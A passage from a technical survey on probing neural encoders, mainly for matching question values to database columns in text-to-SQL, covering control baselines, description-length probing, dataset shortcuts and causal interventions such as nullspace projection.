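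*An untrained encoder* has the same architecture but random weights. If a probe does as well with it as with the trained encoder, the encoder's training wasn't needed for that accuracy. Random layers can be useful because they still mix information from neighbouring words into each vector. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used probes to predict the grammatical relation between two words. Accuracy was 80.9% with ELMo's word embeddings alone, 90.3% after adding an untrained layer, and 94.0% with the trained first layer. So most of the gain over the embeddings didn't require training the layers above them.

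For BART, one can randomise the 12 encoder layers and keep the trained embeddings, as Voita and Titov did with ELMo, or randomise everything, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-2. The first baseline measures what training the layers contributed, and the second measures what all of the pretraining contributed. The second is easier to beat because its embeddings of "Africa" and "continent" are unrelated.

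*Uncontextualised word vectors* give each word the same vector in every sentence. They can come from BART's own embeddings or from an older model such as Word2Vec. If a probe does as well on these vectors as on the full encoder's output, it may need only the general meaning of the words. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), probes predicted from the vectors of two country names whether the countries share a border. They got 85.6% right with BERT and 84.9% with Word2Vec, and close to 50% with either when the labels were shuffled. BERT's accuracy was therefore about 35 points higher than with shuffled labels, but only 0.7 points higher than that of Word2Vec, a much simpler model.

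A lookup table uses no vectors and predicts the column name that appeared most often with the value in training, or the most frequent column name overall if the value is new. Such baselines can be strong. In a test of whether a verb should be singular or plural, Wang and colleagues reached 84.7% accuracy by looking up only the last word before the verb, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the more common form.

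*String matching* compares the spelling of words in the question with the column names, to rule out that the encoder merely detects shared words. The matcher should also be given the words near the value, such as "Airport" in "arriving in ASY Airport", because the encoder can bring them into the value's vector. By the plain ratio used for aligning values, "Airport" scores 78 with DestAirport and 70 with SourceAirport, so the matcher picks the correct column, but only because its name is shorter. If the names were spelled out as "destination airport" and "source airport", the scores would be 54 and 67, and the matcher would pick the wrong column.

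String matching can be right by accident, so the encoder's accuracy on the questions the matcher gets wrong is more useful than the two overall accuracies. The republics question is one that the matcher gets wrong. Searching the table's entries would measure what a parser could look up, but not what the probe could have gained from the spelling of its input, because Shi and colleagues' encoder never sees those entries.

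*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a more flexible text-only baseline, a classifier trained on sequences of three to five characters. It also compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers with a random projection, and notes that this is not a chance baseline because part of the original information survives.

Subtracting a baseline can introduce errors. Braun studied probes for detecting whether a model had seen a benchmark during training, and measured how far they outperformed a text-only baseline. In simulations where the model had not seen the benchmark, one version of the test gave a false positive 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. With more features, the baseline's weights were harder to estimate and its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better. BART's embeddings avoid this problem because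 they have 1,024 dimensions, the same number as the encoder's output, whereas the Word2Vec vectors in Liétard and colleagues' study have only 300.

### Information and ease of access

Hewitt and Liang's approach favours probes that memorise little. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, come to the opposite recommendation, that one should use the most accurate probe available. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property *T* and the vectors *R*:

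$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the vectors are known. For column matching with 27.6 equally likely columns, $H(T)$ would be about 4.8 bits. A probe's average loss on new examples, $H_q(T\mid R)$, is never below the true remaining uncertainty, so

$$I(T;R)\ge H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

A better probe has a lower loss, so it gives a closer estimate. On this view, there is no difference between the probe extracting the property and learning the task.

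If an encoder gives every input different vectors, one could in principle reconstruct the input from them, so under this definition the vectors contain exactly as much information about the property as the text does. A perfect probe would therefore measure only how well the text determines the answer. It would score the same with BART, with GAP and almost certainly with an untrained encoder. The gap between 23.17% and 44.51% must therefore come from how easily a limited probe, with limited training, can extract the information, rather than from a difference in the total amount.

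Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may want to measure ease of extraction, but they don't define it. They instead compare BERT's vectors with fastText's word vectors, which ignore context. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty is 3.61 bits. fastText's vectors leave 0.39 bits of it and BERT's leave 0.23, so context removes another 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In theory it can't do worse, because its vectors also identify the word, so the other results must come from imperfect probes trained on limited data. The same comparison for columns would use the average losses of probes trained on BART's embeddings and on its encoder's output.

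Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language, and point out that a lookup table is the best possible solution to a control task. The disagreement may matter little in practice, since according to Belinkov, later work found that their comparison and the control tasks are almost equivalent as criteria for choosing a probe.

### Description length

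Voita and Titov measure how easily a probe can extract the labels from the encoder's vectors. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, the sender needs few bits.

Their *online code* sends the labels in blocks that end after $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$ examples. The sender transmits the first block without any predictions. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block, and so on. With *K* possible labels, the total length is

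$$L=t_1\log_2 K+\sum_{b=2}^{S}\ \sum_{j=t_{b-1}+1}^{t_b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

where $q_{b-1}(y_j\mid x_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_{b-1}$ examples gives to the correct label of example *j*. A probe that learns quickly saves bits in the early blocks, so the length reflects how much data the probe needs as well as how accurate it finally becomes.

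Suppose there are 800 values, each with 28 possible columns, and the blocks end after 100, 200, 400 and 800 values. The first block costs 100 × log₂ 28 = 481 bits for any encoder. The other blocks depend on the probe's average loss, which is invented here:

| | Values 101–200 | Values 201–400 | Values 401–800 | Total with first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A, bits per value | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1,931 bits |
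| Encoder B, bits per value | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2,231 bits |

Both probes end with the same loss, but the labels take 300 fewer bits to encode with encoder A because its probe learned the task from fewer examples. Without a probe, the labels would take 3,846 bits.

An alternative, the *variational code*, charges directly for the probe's weights:

$$L=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_w(y_j\mid x_j)}\Big]$$

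α is a distribution over the weights *w* that the sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length for how training changed the weights, and the second is the code length for the labels given those weights. A probe that must memorise many separate facts needs a longer description.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers. With ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the online code needed 302 kilobits for the random labels and only 173 for the real ones. With the first contextual layer, it needed 515 and 96. The probe could memorise the random labels, but only with much more data. Of ten probe designs tested on the embeddings, eight were more accurate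 on the random labels, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real ones.

The length of the online code also separates trained from untrained encoders somewhat more clearly than accuracy does. When the task was naming grammatical relations, the trained layer's accuracy was only 3.7 points higher than the untrained layer's, but its code was 30% shorter (74 kilobits compared with 106).

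The online code is easier to add to a column probe, since it needs only the ordinary probe and repeated training. Databases differ in their number of columns, so the code length of each value in the first block is the logarithm of its own database's column count. Each later block should contain databases that the probe hasn't seen, or memorised answers will shorten the code. The result depends on the order of the databases, so it should be averaged over several orders. The probe also has to train to convergence on every block. With a learning rate as low as 0.00001, slow optimisation could produce a long code even if the encoder's vectors made the columns easy to find.

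## Ruling out shortcuts in the question and the schema

If a probe does much better on real labels than on random ones and also beats every baseline, the encoder's vectors contain information that points to the right column, but that information may not be a link between the value and the column. Braun notes that probes that separate two sets of texts will use anything that separates them. A column probe could use a column name next to the value, the value's type, the column's place in the schema, or a sign that the question uses the column. All of these can be real properties of the encoder, and some help a parser, but none requires the encoder to know, for example, that a republic is a form of government.

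### Column names next to the value

If a question asks for airports "whose city is Aberdeen", the probe can link "Aberdeen" to the column City even if the encoder has not learned that Aberdeen is a city. Attention can bring information from the word "city" into the vector for "Aberdeen", and the probe can then match "city" with the column name. An easy way to test for this shortcut is to replace "Aberdeen" with a made-up word, because a probe that relies on the shortcut would do equally well.

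Spider's questions often name the column. According to Deng and colleagues, the question names every column that the gold SQL compares with a value in 39.2% of the development examples. In eight older single-domain datasets, the highest figure was 11.4%, and in three it was zero. Wang and colleagues, who developed the Proton method, report that string matching can find most mentions of tables and columns in Spider. They suspect this is because the annotators saw the schema while they wrote the questions.

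Results on Spider-Syn, the synonym version of the development questions, show that parsers rely on these repeated words. In *Re-appraising the Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL*, Gan, Chen and Purver (2023) tested RAT-SQL on Spider-Syn with and without the features that mark which question words also occur in a table or column name. *OmniSQL* (2025), which introduced a family of models trained on 2.5 million machine-generated examples, gives results for newer systems. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

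| System | Original questions | With synonyms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7 | 48.2 | 21.5 |
| The same, without word-match features | 69.3 | 52.7 | 16.6 |
| RAT-SQL with GAP | 71.8 | 54.6 | 17.2 |
| The same, without word-match features | 71.7 | 58.7 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 59.6 | 11.3 |
| OmniSQL-32B | 80.9 | 69.7 | 11.2 |

The RAT-SQL figures measure exact match, and the other two measure whether the query returns the right results on several versions of the database, so only the losses are roughly comparable.

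The GAP rows matter most for the probe. Removing the word-match features reduces the loss by only about a quarter, from 17.2 points to 13.0. The remaining loss must come from the encoder or from what the parser learned on top of it, so the GAP encoder probably also relies partly on shared words. However, the test doesn't isolate values, because Spider-Syn changes schema words anywhere in the question, including those for the output columns.

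*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the probe's task. It uses 15,000 question pairs to measure a parser's accuracy before and after one kind of change. In one group of 304 questions, the change leaves only the value to imply the column, as when "students who do not own cats as pets" becomes "students who don't own cats". The language model T5-3B, fine-tuned on Spider, fell from 66.1% to 50.0% on these questions. PICARD, a T5-3B parser that also receives matching database entries and rejects invalid SQL as it writes, fell from 82.9% to 69.4%. PICARD lost only 1.3 points on paraphrases that didn't specifically target the words for columns, values or SQL operations, so rewording alone doesn't explain the larger loss.

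The same material can test a probe. Deng and colleagues built Spider-Realistic by editing 508 development questions to remove or paraphrase the names of all columns except the output columns. For example, pets that "have a greater weight than 10" became pets that "are over 10 lbs". Only 1.8% of the edited examples still name every column that the SQL compares with a value. The SQL stayed the same, so the column labels carry over and only the spans need aligning again. One can then run the trained probe on both versions of each question, leaving out thresholds such as the 10 above. Similar accuracy on both versions would mean the encoder doesn't need the column name in the question, while a sharp drop would mean much of the original score depended on it.

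The comparison also needs a paraphrase that keeps the column name, such as "airports that have Aberdeen as their city", because an encoder may do worse on any unfamiliar wording. In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write ten paraphrases of each question and ranked them by how far their grammatical structure departed from the original. On the most distant paraphrases, all six language models they tested lost more than 10 points of accuracy on Spider, but accuracy hardly changed on BIRD.

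Safarzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had seen Spider, which is five years older than BIRD, during training. Another possible reason is that Spider's questions follow the column names closely, so rewording them removes more clues. Paraphrases that keep the column names help distinguish the two explanations, because they change the familiar wording but leave those clues in place.

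### The value's type

In "cars built in 1980", the probe may need to recognise only that 1980 is a year and that one column has "year" in its name. This shortcut is always right when there is one such column, but only half the time when there are two, such as birth year and death year. Studies should therefore report accuracy by the number of columns that could hold the value, and compare it with a random guess among them.

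This shortcut differs only in degree from the knowledge the probe is meant to find, because knowing that Africa is a continent is also knowledge of a type, just a finer one. It makes sense to decide in advance which types count as too coarse. Text, number and date are an obvious choice because database schemas usually record them.

Replacing a value with one from another column tests whether the probe uses more than the value's coarse type. If "List the French singers" becomes "List the jazz singers", the correct column changes from Citizenship to Genre, although both values are text and the rest of the sentence is the same. A probe that relies on the surrounding words or always picks the same column will give the same answer twice, so the pair should count as correct only if both answers are right. Another pair, with "Italian" in place of "French", checks that the prediction stays the same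 when the correct column hasn't changed.

Chang and colleagues tested replacing a value with another from the same column, but not with one from a different column. PICARD's accuracy barely changed, from 64.7% to 65.1%, while RAT-SQL's fell from 57.5% to 51.2%. An example from Wang and colleagues suggests that replacements between columns would be harder. Given a question about singers "who are not French", the parser LGESQL compared "French" with the singer's name instead of the citizenship. Wang and colleagues chose this example to show what Proton corrects, so it doesn't indicate how common the error is.

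### Column order and common names

Many tables begin with an identifier followed by a name. If values often belong to the second column, a probe can gain accuracy from column position alone. To test this, one can shuffle the columns, run the encoder again and count how often the probe changes its answer. The shuffling should stay within each table, because neighbouring names help to show what a column like "name" refers to. If accuracy falls, retraining the probe on shuffled schemas shows how accurate it can be without a fixed column order.

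Other layout changes may matter too. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) found that systems based on large language models produced substantially different SQL and answers for logically equivalent schemas with the same data.

Replacing every column name with a meaningless code stops a probe from preferring common names such as "name" or "country", which shuffling does not. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such codes (for example "c_06e4c") to test a text-to-SQL agent. The agent saw business terms and normally learned the real table and column names from a tool. Without the tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to guess the names, and it solved 76.8% of the tasks with the original names, which resembled the business terms, but 22.2% with codes. When the agent could look up the names, the codes made almost no difference (88.4% with the original names and 87.4%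 with codes).

Even the 22.2% came from a leak, because some descriptions contained sample SQL that showed the new codes. The agent made 72 runs on the 24 tasks without this leak and solved none of them. A probing experiment that uses codes needs the same check, because a column's name may also appear in a table name or elsewhere in the input.

With codes, the association between "republic" and "form of government" no longer helps. Any accuracy above chance must come from something else, such as column order. A fall in accuracy is less informative, because the codes also make the input unlike anything in the encoder's training data.

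### Marks on the columns a question uses

Training the GAP encoder with Column Prediction may give the probe a more effective shortcut. This objective trains the encoder to make the averaged vectors of columns that a question uses differ from those of unused columns. The probe of Shi and colleagues averages the same tokens, so its inputs also contain this difference.

Suppose the mark adds a fixed vector *r* to every used column. With $u_j=1$ for a used column and 0 for an unused one, the column vector is $y_j=y_j^0+u_j r$, and the probe's score becomes

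$$x_i^\top A\,y_j=x_i^\top A\,y_j^0+u_j\,(x_i^\top A\,r)$$

If the term in brackets is about the same number β for every value, each used column gains β regardless of which value the probe is matching. Training can find a matrix *A* that does this if the value vectors share a component. They don't need to share one if the probe's linear transformation includes a constant term, as it does by default in PyTorch.

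If the encoder marks *m* of *n* columns and the probe has no other information, each marked column gets the probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\beta}}{m\,e^{\beta}+n-m}$$

With 3 marked columns out of 28 and β = 5, this probability is 0.316, and it approaches 1/3 as β grows. The loss falls from 3.33 to 1.15, so training strongly favours this solution. On questions with a single value, the probe then scores 33% without using any link between the value and its column, compared with 3.6% for random guessing.

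This could explain why Column Prediction scored as high as 44.51%. Many questions use fewer than three columns. "How many countries are republics?" uses only GovernmentForm, so a perfect mark identifies the right column every time. If a third of the single-value questions used one column, a third two and a third three, the probe would get (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 61% of them right.

A probe that relied only on a mark would fail on questions whose values belong to different columns, because it would choose the same column for every value. If 70.6% of the questions have only one value, as in Spider's training set, and the probe is right on 61% of those but fails on all questions with several values, its instance-level accuracy is 0.706 × 0.61 = 43%.

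This is a hypothesis, since Shi and colleagues didn't test for a mark. The calculation uses an invented mix of used columns, and a real mark would be imperfect, so it shows only that a mark could produce a score of about this size. Masking may also create a weaker mark, because knowing which columns the question is about helps an encoder that uses the question to restore hidden column names.

A mark can also result from real knowledge. In the question about African republics, only the word "republics" indicates that GovernmentForm is used, so an encoder that marks this column must have connected that word to the column. But the mark doesn't show which word it came from, and it raises the column's score for "Africa" as much as for "republics". When the question names the column, the encoder can place the mark without knowing anything about the value.

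Controls with random labels can't detect this shortcut. Randomly chosen rules and labels shuffled within a database are mostly unrelated to which columns the question uses, so control accuracy stays low and selectivity looks high even when the probe relies on the shortcut. Comparing against an untrained encoder doesn't reveal it either, because that encoder has never learned to mark those columns.

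The same problem can arise in training. Deng and colleagues trained their encoder, STRUG, to match values to columns by scoring the concatenated vectors of a word and a column. If the scoring network is a single linear layer, as their description suggests, it ranks the columns in the same order for every word, just as a linear probe would. The encoder can then learn from this objective which columns a sentence mentions, but not which value belongs to which column.

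### Tests that a mark alone cannot pass

The easiest check is to train a probe without the value's vector, so that it learns only a weight vector *b* and scores each column as $b\cdot y_j$. If it does nearly as well as the full probe on questions with one value, most of the full probe's accuracy comes from the column vectors alone. These vectors may still reflect knowledge about the value, as with "republics", but the probe isn't matching the value to the column.

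Another check restricts the probe's choice to the columns that the gold SQL uses. The encoder still receives the full schema, so its vectors don't change, but the softmax covers only the used columns. For the question about African republics, these are LifeExpectancy, Continent and GovernmentForm. If all three carry the same mark, the probe can't use it to choose between them, and random guessing is right 33% of the time. LifeExpectancy is numerical, so the probe could still rule it out from the value's type. A stricter version therefore keeps only the columns that the SQL compares with a value, and leaves out questions with only one such column.

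Even used columns may carry marks of different strength. Questions with two values in two different columns make it possible to remove this effect. Instead of predicting a column for each value, one compares the correct pairing with the swapped one:

$$D=(s_{11}+s_{22})-(s_{12}+s_{21})$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of value *i* with column *j*, and value 1 belongs to column 1. The pairing is correct if *D* is positive. In this example with made-up scores, the last column adds 3 points for a stronger mark on GovernmentForm.

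| Value | Continent | GovernmentForm | GovernmentForm with a stronger mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| republics | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The probe gets both values right without the extra mark, but picks GovernmentForm for both when the mark is added. *D* is 2.0 either way: (2.0 + 2.5) − (1.5 + 1.0) without the mark and (2.0 + 5.5) − (4.5 + 1.0) with it. The mark cancels because each pairing includes each column once. Any other column preference that doesn't depend on the value, such as one for a common name or an early position, cancels in the same way. If there is no link between values and columns, *D* is zero apart from noise, and the probe should get about half the pairings right.

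The pairing test doesn't control for column names next to the values or for differences in type. It is therefore most useful on questions that name neither column and contain two values of the same type.

Few questions qualify. If the development set resembles the training set, about 140 of its 1,034 questions have two values. In some of these, both values belong to the same column, as in "French or Italian singers", and others contain numbers that belong to no column. If 100 questions remain, the standard error is 5 points, so accuracy would have to reach about 60% to be clearly better than guessing. One can also test on the two-value questions in the training set by training several probes, each with a different group of databases held out.

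### Reading results by group

A single accuracy figure does not show which shortcuts the probe could have used. The table below uses invented figures to show how to report the results separately for questions with one value. Each row represents 100 questions, and the last column shows what a perfect mark would achieve without any link to the value.

| Question names the column | Columns used | GAP, masking | GAP, masking and Column Prediction | Perfect mark alone |
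|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 55% | 88% | 100% |
| Yes | 3 | 50% | 58% | 33% |
| No | 1 | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| No | 3 | 22% | 28% | 33% |

Column Prediction leads by 20.5 points overall, 59.75% to 39.25%. Its lead is 33 to 35 points when the question uses one column, but only 6 to 8 when it uses three. We would expect this if the objective had mainly taught the encoder to mark the columns a question uses. Better matching of values to columns should also have helped with three columns.

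Accuracy is also higher when the question names the column. With three used columns, the Column Prediction encoder gets 58% right on these questions and 28% on the others. The questions without column names may be harder in other ways, so pairs of questions edited to differ only in whether they name the column would give a better estimate of the effect.

The bottom row is the closest to the republics problem, because the question doesn't name the column and a mark leaves three candidates. Column Prediction leads there by 6 points, which is about one standard error with 100 questions per encoder and too little to show that it improves the link. A mark would be an unlikely explanation for Column Prediction's higher accuracy if its lead in this row were as large as in the others and it also did better on the pairing test.

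## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

If an encoder pairs text values with the right columns even when the question names neither column, its vectors contain a link between values and columns. A parser built on the encoder may still choose its columns in some other way. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing the vectors or the attention inside a working parser and checking whether the SQL changes.

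### Why a parser may not use the link

Training a probe finds whatever directions in the vectors predict the column, but a parser is trained to produce the right query by any means, and it often has evidence that is easier to use than those directions. RAT-SQL, for example, can match "Africa" to its column by searching the database, without the encoder's help. It also has eight layers of its own after the encoder, which Shi and colleagues describe as modelling the connections between the question and the tables. These layers could link "republics" to GovernmentForm even if the encoder had not.

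Fine-tuning the encoder as part of a parser adds to the uncertainty, because it can create the link between a value and its column, move it to other directions or overwrite it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier results that suggest caution. Tamkin and colleagues found that probing scores did not correlate with the benefit of a model's layers after fine-tuning, and Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require.

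A probe on the frozen encoder is weak evidence about the finished parser. It makes more sense to fine-tune the parser, freeze it, and then run both the probe and the interventions on those weights.

### Blanking and restoring vectors in a T5 parser

*On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models*, by Yutong Shao and Ndapa Nakashole, comes closest to this for text-to-SQL. They studied T5-large (24 encoder and 24 decoder layers) after prefix-tuning it on Spider. Prefix-tuning leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a few extra entries that every token can attend to, in this case ten per attention module.

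The table shows how accurately their probes recovered the relation between two input items, or the name of a table or column, from the tuned model, the original T5 and a T5 with random weights.

| Probe | Tuned | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation, linear | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Relation, one hidden layer | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Name of table or column | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

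Most of the information was thus present before T5 had any text-to-SQL training. Full fine-tuning might have made a larger difference than prefix-tuning did.

One of the 40 relations holds when a word in the question occurs as an entry in the column, which resembles column-value matching. For this relation, the linear probe's F1 rose with tuning from 0.74 to 0.83 when the word came first in the pair, but fell from 0.79 to 0.77 when the column came first. With 125 examples of each order, neither change is clearly larger than chance. If the input listed matching entries beside the column names, as PICARD's does, the probe would only have to detect a repeated word.

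To test whether the parser uses what the probe reads, Shao and Nakashole gave the decoder the correct query up to a column name and recorded the probability of that name. If the name had several tokens, they used the lowest token probability. They kept only the cases that the parser got right with its vectors unchanged, where the recorded probability averaged about 0.99. They then replaced selected vectors with zeros. Adding random noise instead, as earlier work had done, rarely changed the predictions.

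The middle column of the next table shows the probability after they blanked some of the encoder's final vectors. For the last column, they blanked the question's words at the input, which by itself lowers the probability to 0.25, and then put back some of the final vectors from an undisturbed run.

| Part of the input | These vectors blanked | Question blanked, these vectors restored |
|---|---|---|
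| The correct column | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| All other tables and columns | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| All tables and columns | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| The question | 0.91 | 0.57 |

Blanking the correct column's vector nearly halves the probability, but this is weak evidence for a link, because the same vector holds the name the decoder has to write. Restoring the vector is more informative because the column names stayed in the input throughout this test. The rise from 0.25 to 0.68 must therefore come mostly from what the vector had taken in from the question, though part of it may come from undoing the distortion that the zeros caused.

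The column's vector could simply be taking in information that the question uses this column. In one attention head of the encoder's last layer, columns that belonged in the query directed 73% of their attention to the question, compared with 6% for other columns. A classifier trained on such attention weights identified the columns in the query with an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the full parser and 0.60 for exact name matching. T5's encoder therefore seems to identify which columns a question needs, but these results don't show whether it also identifies which value belongs to which column.

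### Why blocking one route did little

The word "republics" can influence which column the model chooses in two ways. In the encoder, GovernmentForm can attend to the question, so that its vector includes information about the word's meaning and the decoder needs only that vector. The decoder can also attend to the question directly and then select a matching column.

Shao and Nakashole blocked each route separately and then both together, using two methods. The first sets the blocked attention weights to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The second sets the blocked scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which redistributes the lost weight among the remaining tokens. If 70% of a column's attention goes to the question, zeroing leaves the other 30% as it is, while redistribution scales it up to 100%. The table shows the probability of the correct column.

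| Blocked attention | Zeroed | Redistributed |
|---|---|---|
| From tables and columns to the question, in the encoder | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| From the decoder to the question | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Zeroing either route alone lowers the probability by about 0.08. Zeroing both lowers it by 0.35, about twice the sum of the separate losses (0.17). With redistribution, the joint loss is also nearly twice the sum, 0.69 compared with 0.38. Each route therefore makes up for much of the loss when the other is blocked, which Shao and Nakashole call "duplicative robustness". A small effect from blocking one route thus doesn't show that the parser doesn't use it.

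The encoder route looks much more important with redistribution than with zeroing. Shao and Nakashole suggest that attention to the question also keeps irrelevant tokens from contributing. If so, part of the damage comes from redistribution letting in irrelevant information, and the loss under zeroing is the better estimate of what the question contributes.

Blocking damages complete queries more than single column names. Without blocking, the parser returned the right result for 68% of Spider's development questions. Blocking the encoder route reduced this to 54% with zeroing and 24% with redistribution, and blocking the decoder's access to the question with redistribution reduced it to 8%. Shao and Nakashole read 50 of the queries produced without that access and found that the most common faults were a missing condition or a missing function such as a count. The parser in the republics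 example made the same kind of mistake. The test on single columns can't detect this mistake because the supplied query already contains the word WHERE, which shows that a condition follows.

All of these interventions remove everything the question contributes, whether from a value, a column name or a verb. None of them targets the directions in which the probe found a relation. The study therefore shows that the relations can be decoded and that the parser uses the question to choose columns, but it doesn't show that the parser uses those relations to make the choice.

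### Removing one property at a time

Amnesic probing makes that connection for other properties. Elazar and colleagues train a linear probe and then delete the part of every vector that the probe relies on. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the new vector is

$$h'=h-(h\cdot w)\,w$$

Researchers use iterative nullspace projection to test whether the model uses the column information a probe reads. They delete the probe's directions from the model's representations, train another probe on what is left, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. If the model's output then gets worse, and deleting the same number of random directions does less harm, the model probably used the column information.

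The test model was BERT, whose last-layer vectors have 768 dimensions. BERT originally predicted 94% of the words correctly from these vectors when the words were visible in the input. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Property | Probe | Directions deleted | Words predicted afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
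| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT evidently uses parts of speech to predict words. It also encodes where phrases start, since the probe reaches 85% accuracy when guessing would reach 59%. But deleting this information doesn't make its predictions worse. Across these five properties and a sixth, grammatical relations, the correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read accurately.

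Whether a model uses a property can also depend on the task. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, so that BERT had to infer them from context, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively.

The deleted directions may also carry other information that correlates with the property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true tags back to the model after the deletion and retrained its output layer. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing tags could account for the drop in accuracy.

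The procedure needs a small change for a column probe because every database has different columns. One can delete the directions that the matrix $W_v$ extracts from the value's vector, train a new probe and repeat. Each round removes up to *k* directions, where *k* is the projection size. Four rounds with *k* = 256 could delete all 1,024 dimensions of BART's vectors, so a projection size of 8 or 16 is more suitable.

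### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Many studies delete only one direction. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, did this with Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. Their probe detected truth with 77% accuracy, but deleting its direction restored none of the correct answers the model had suppressed. They take this as proof that decodable information need not control what a model writes.

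That general point is right, but this kind of test can't establish it. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why with a vector that contains the same property twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*). Suppose the probe uses the first number. Setting it to zero gives (0, *y*), and the old probe fails, but a new probe can read the property from the second. If the model depends on the first number, its accuracy collapses even though the property is still available. If it depends on the second, its accuracy doesn't change even though the model needs the property. Neither result shows whether the model could do without the property.

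Jiang tested this on small models trained to track a state, such as whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On two of the three tasks, deleting one direction lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which by itself would suggest that they didn't use the property. Repeated deletion removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. In two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, it removed 71% and 89%, compared with under 3% for random directions.

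Repeated deletion has limits too. In the pretrained models, a probe often still beat chance after Jiang had deleted 256 directions, and nonlinear information can survive even when every linear probe fails. Later layers may also rebuild information deleted from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

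### A probe that decodes best but changes nothing

How researchers train a probe also affects whether the model uses the directions they find. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) looked for the direction in which Llama-2-7B represents a person's birth year. They found one direction with ordinary least squares, which minimises only prediction error, and another with ridge regression, which also penalises large weights. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search to look for the direction that best changes the model's output, without optimising for decoding.

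To test a direction *v*, they took a person born in, say, the 1920s and replaced the part of that person's vector along *v* with the same part from someone born in the 1980s:

$$a'=a_{\text{base}}+(v\cdot a_{\text{source}}-v\cdot a_{\text{base}})\,v$$

If Llama uses the direction, its prediction should move from the 1920s towards the 1980s. The intervention error measures how far the prediction still is from the source's decade.

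| Direction | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The least-squares probe decoded best, but changing the vector along its direction had no effect. The error was 13.7, the same as without any intervention.

The variance explains this result. In a basis where the activations are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each direction is

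$$w=\frac{\operatorname{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the birth year, $\sigma^2$ its variance, *n* the number of examples and *λ* the ridge penalty. Least squares sets *λ* to 0. Even a direction that has nothing to do with the birth year shows a small covariance in any finite sample, typically $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the birth year. Dividing this by a tiny variance produces a large weight.

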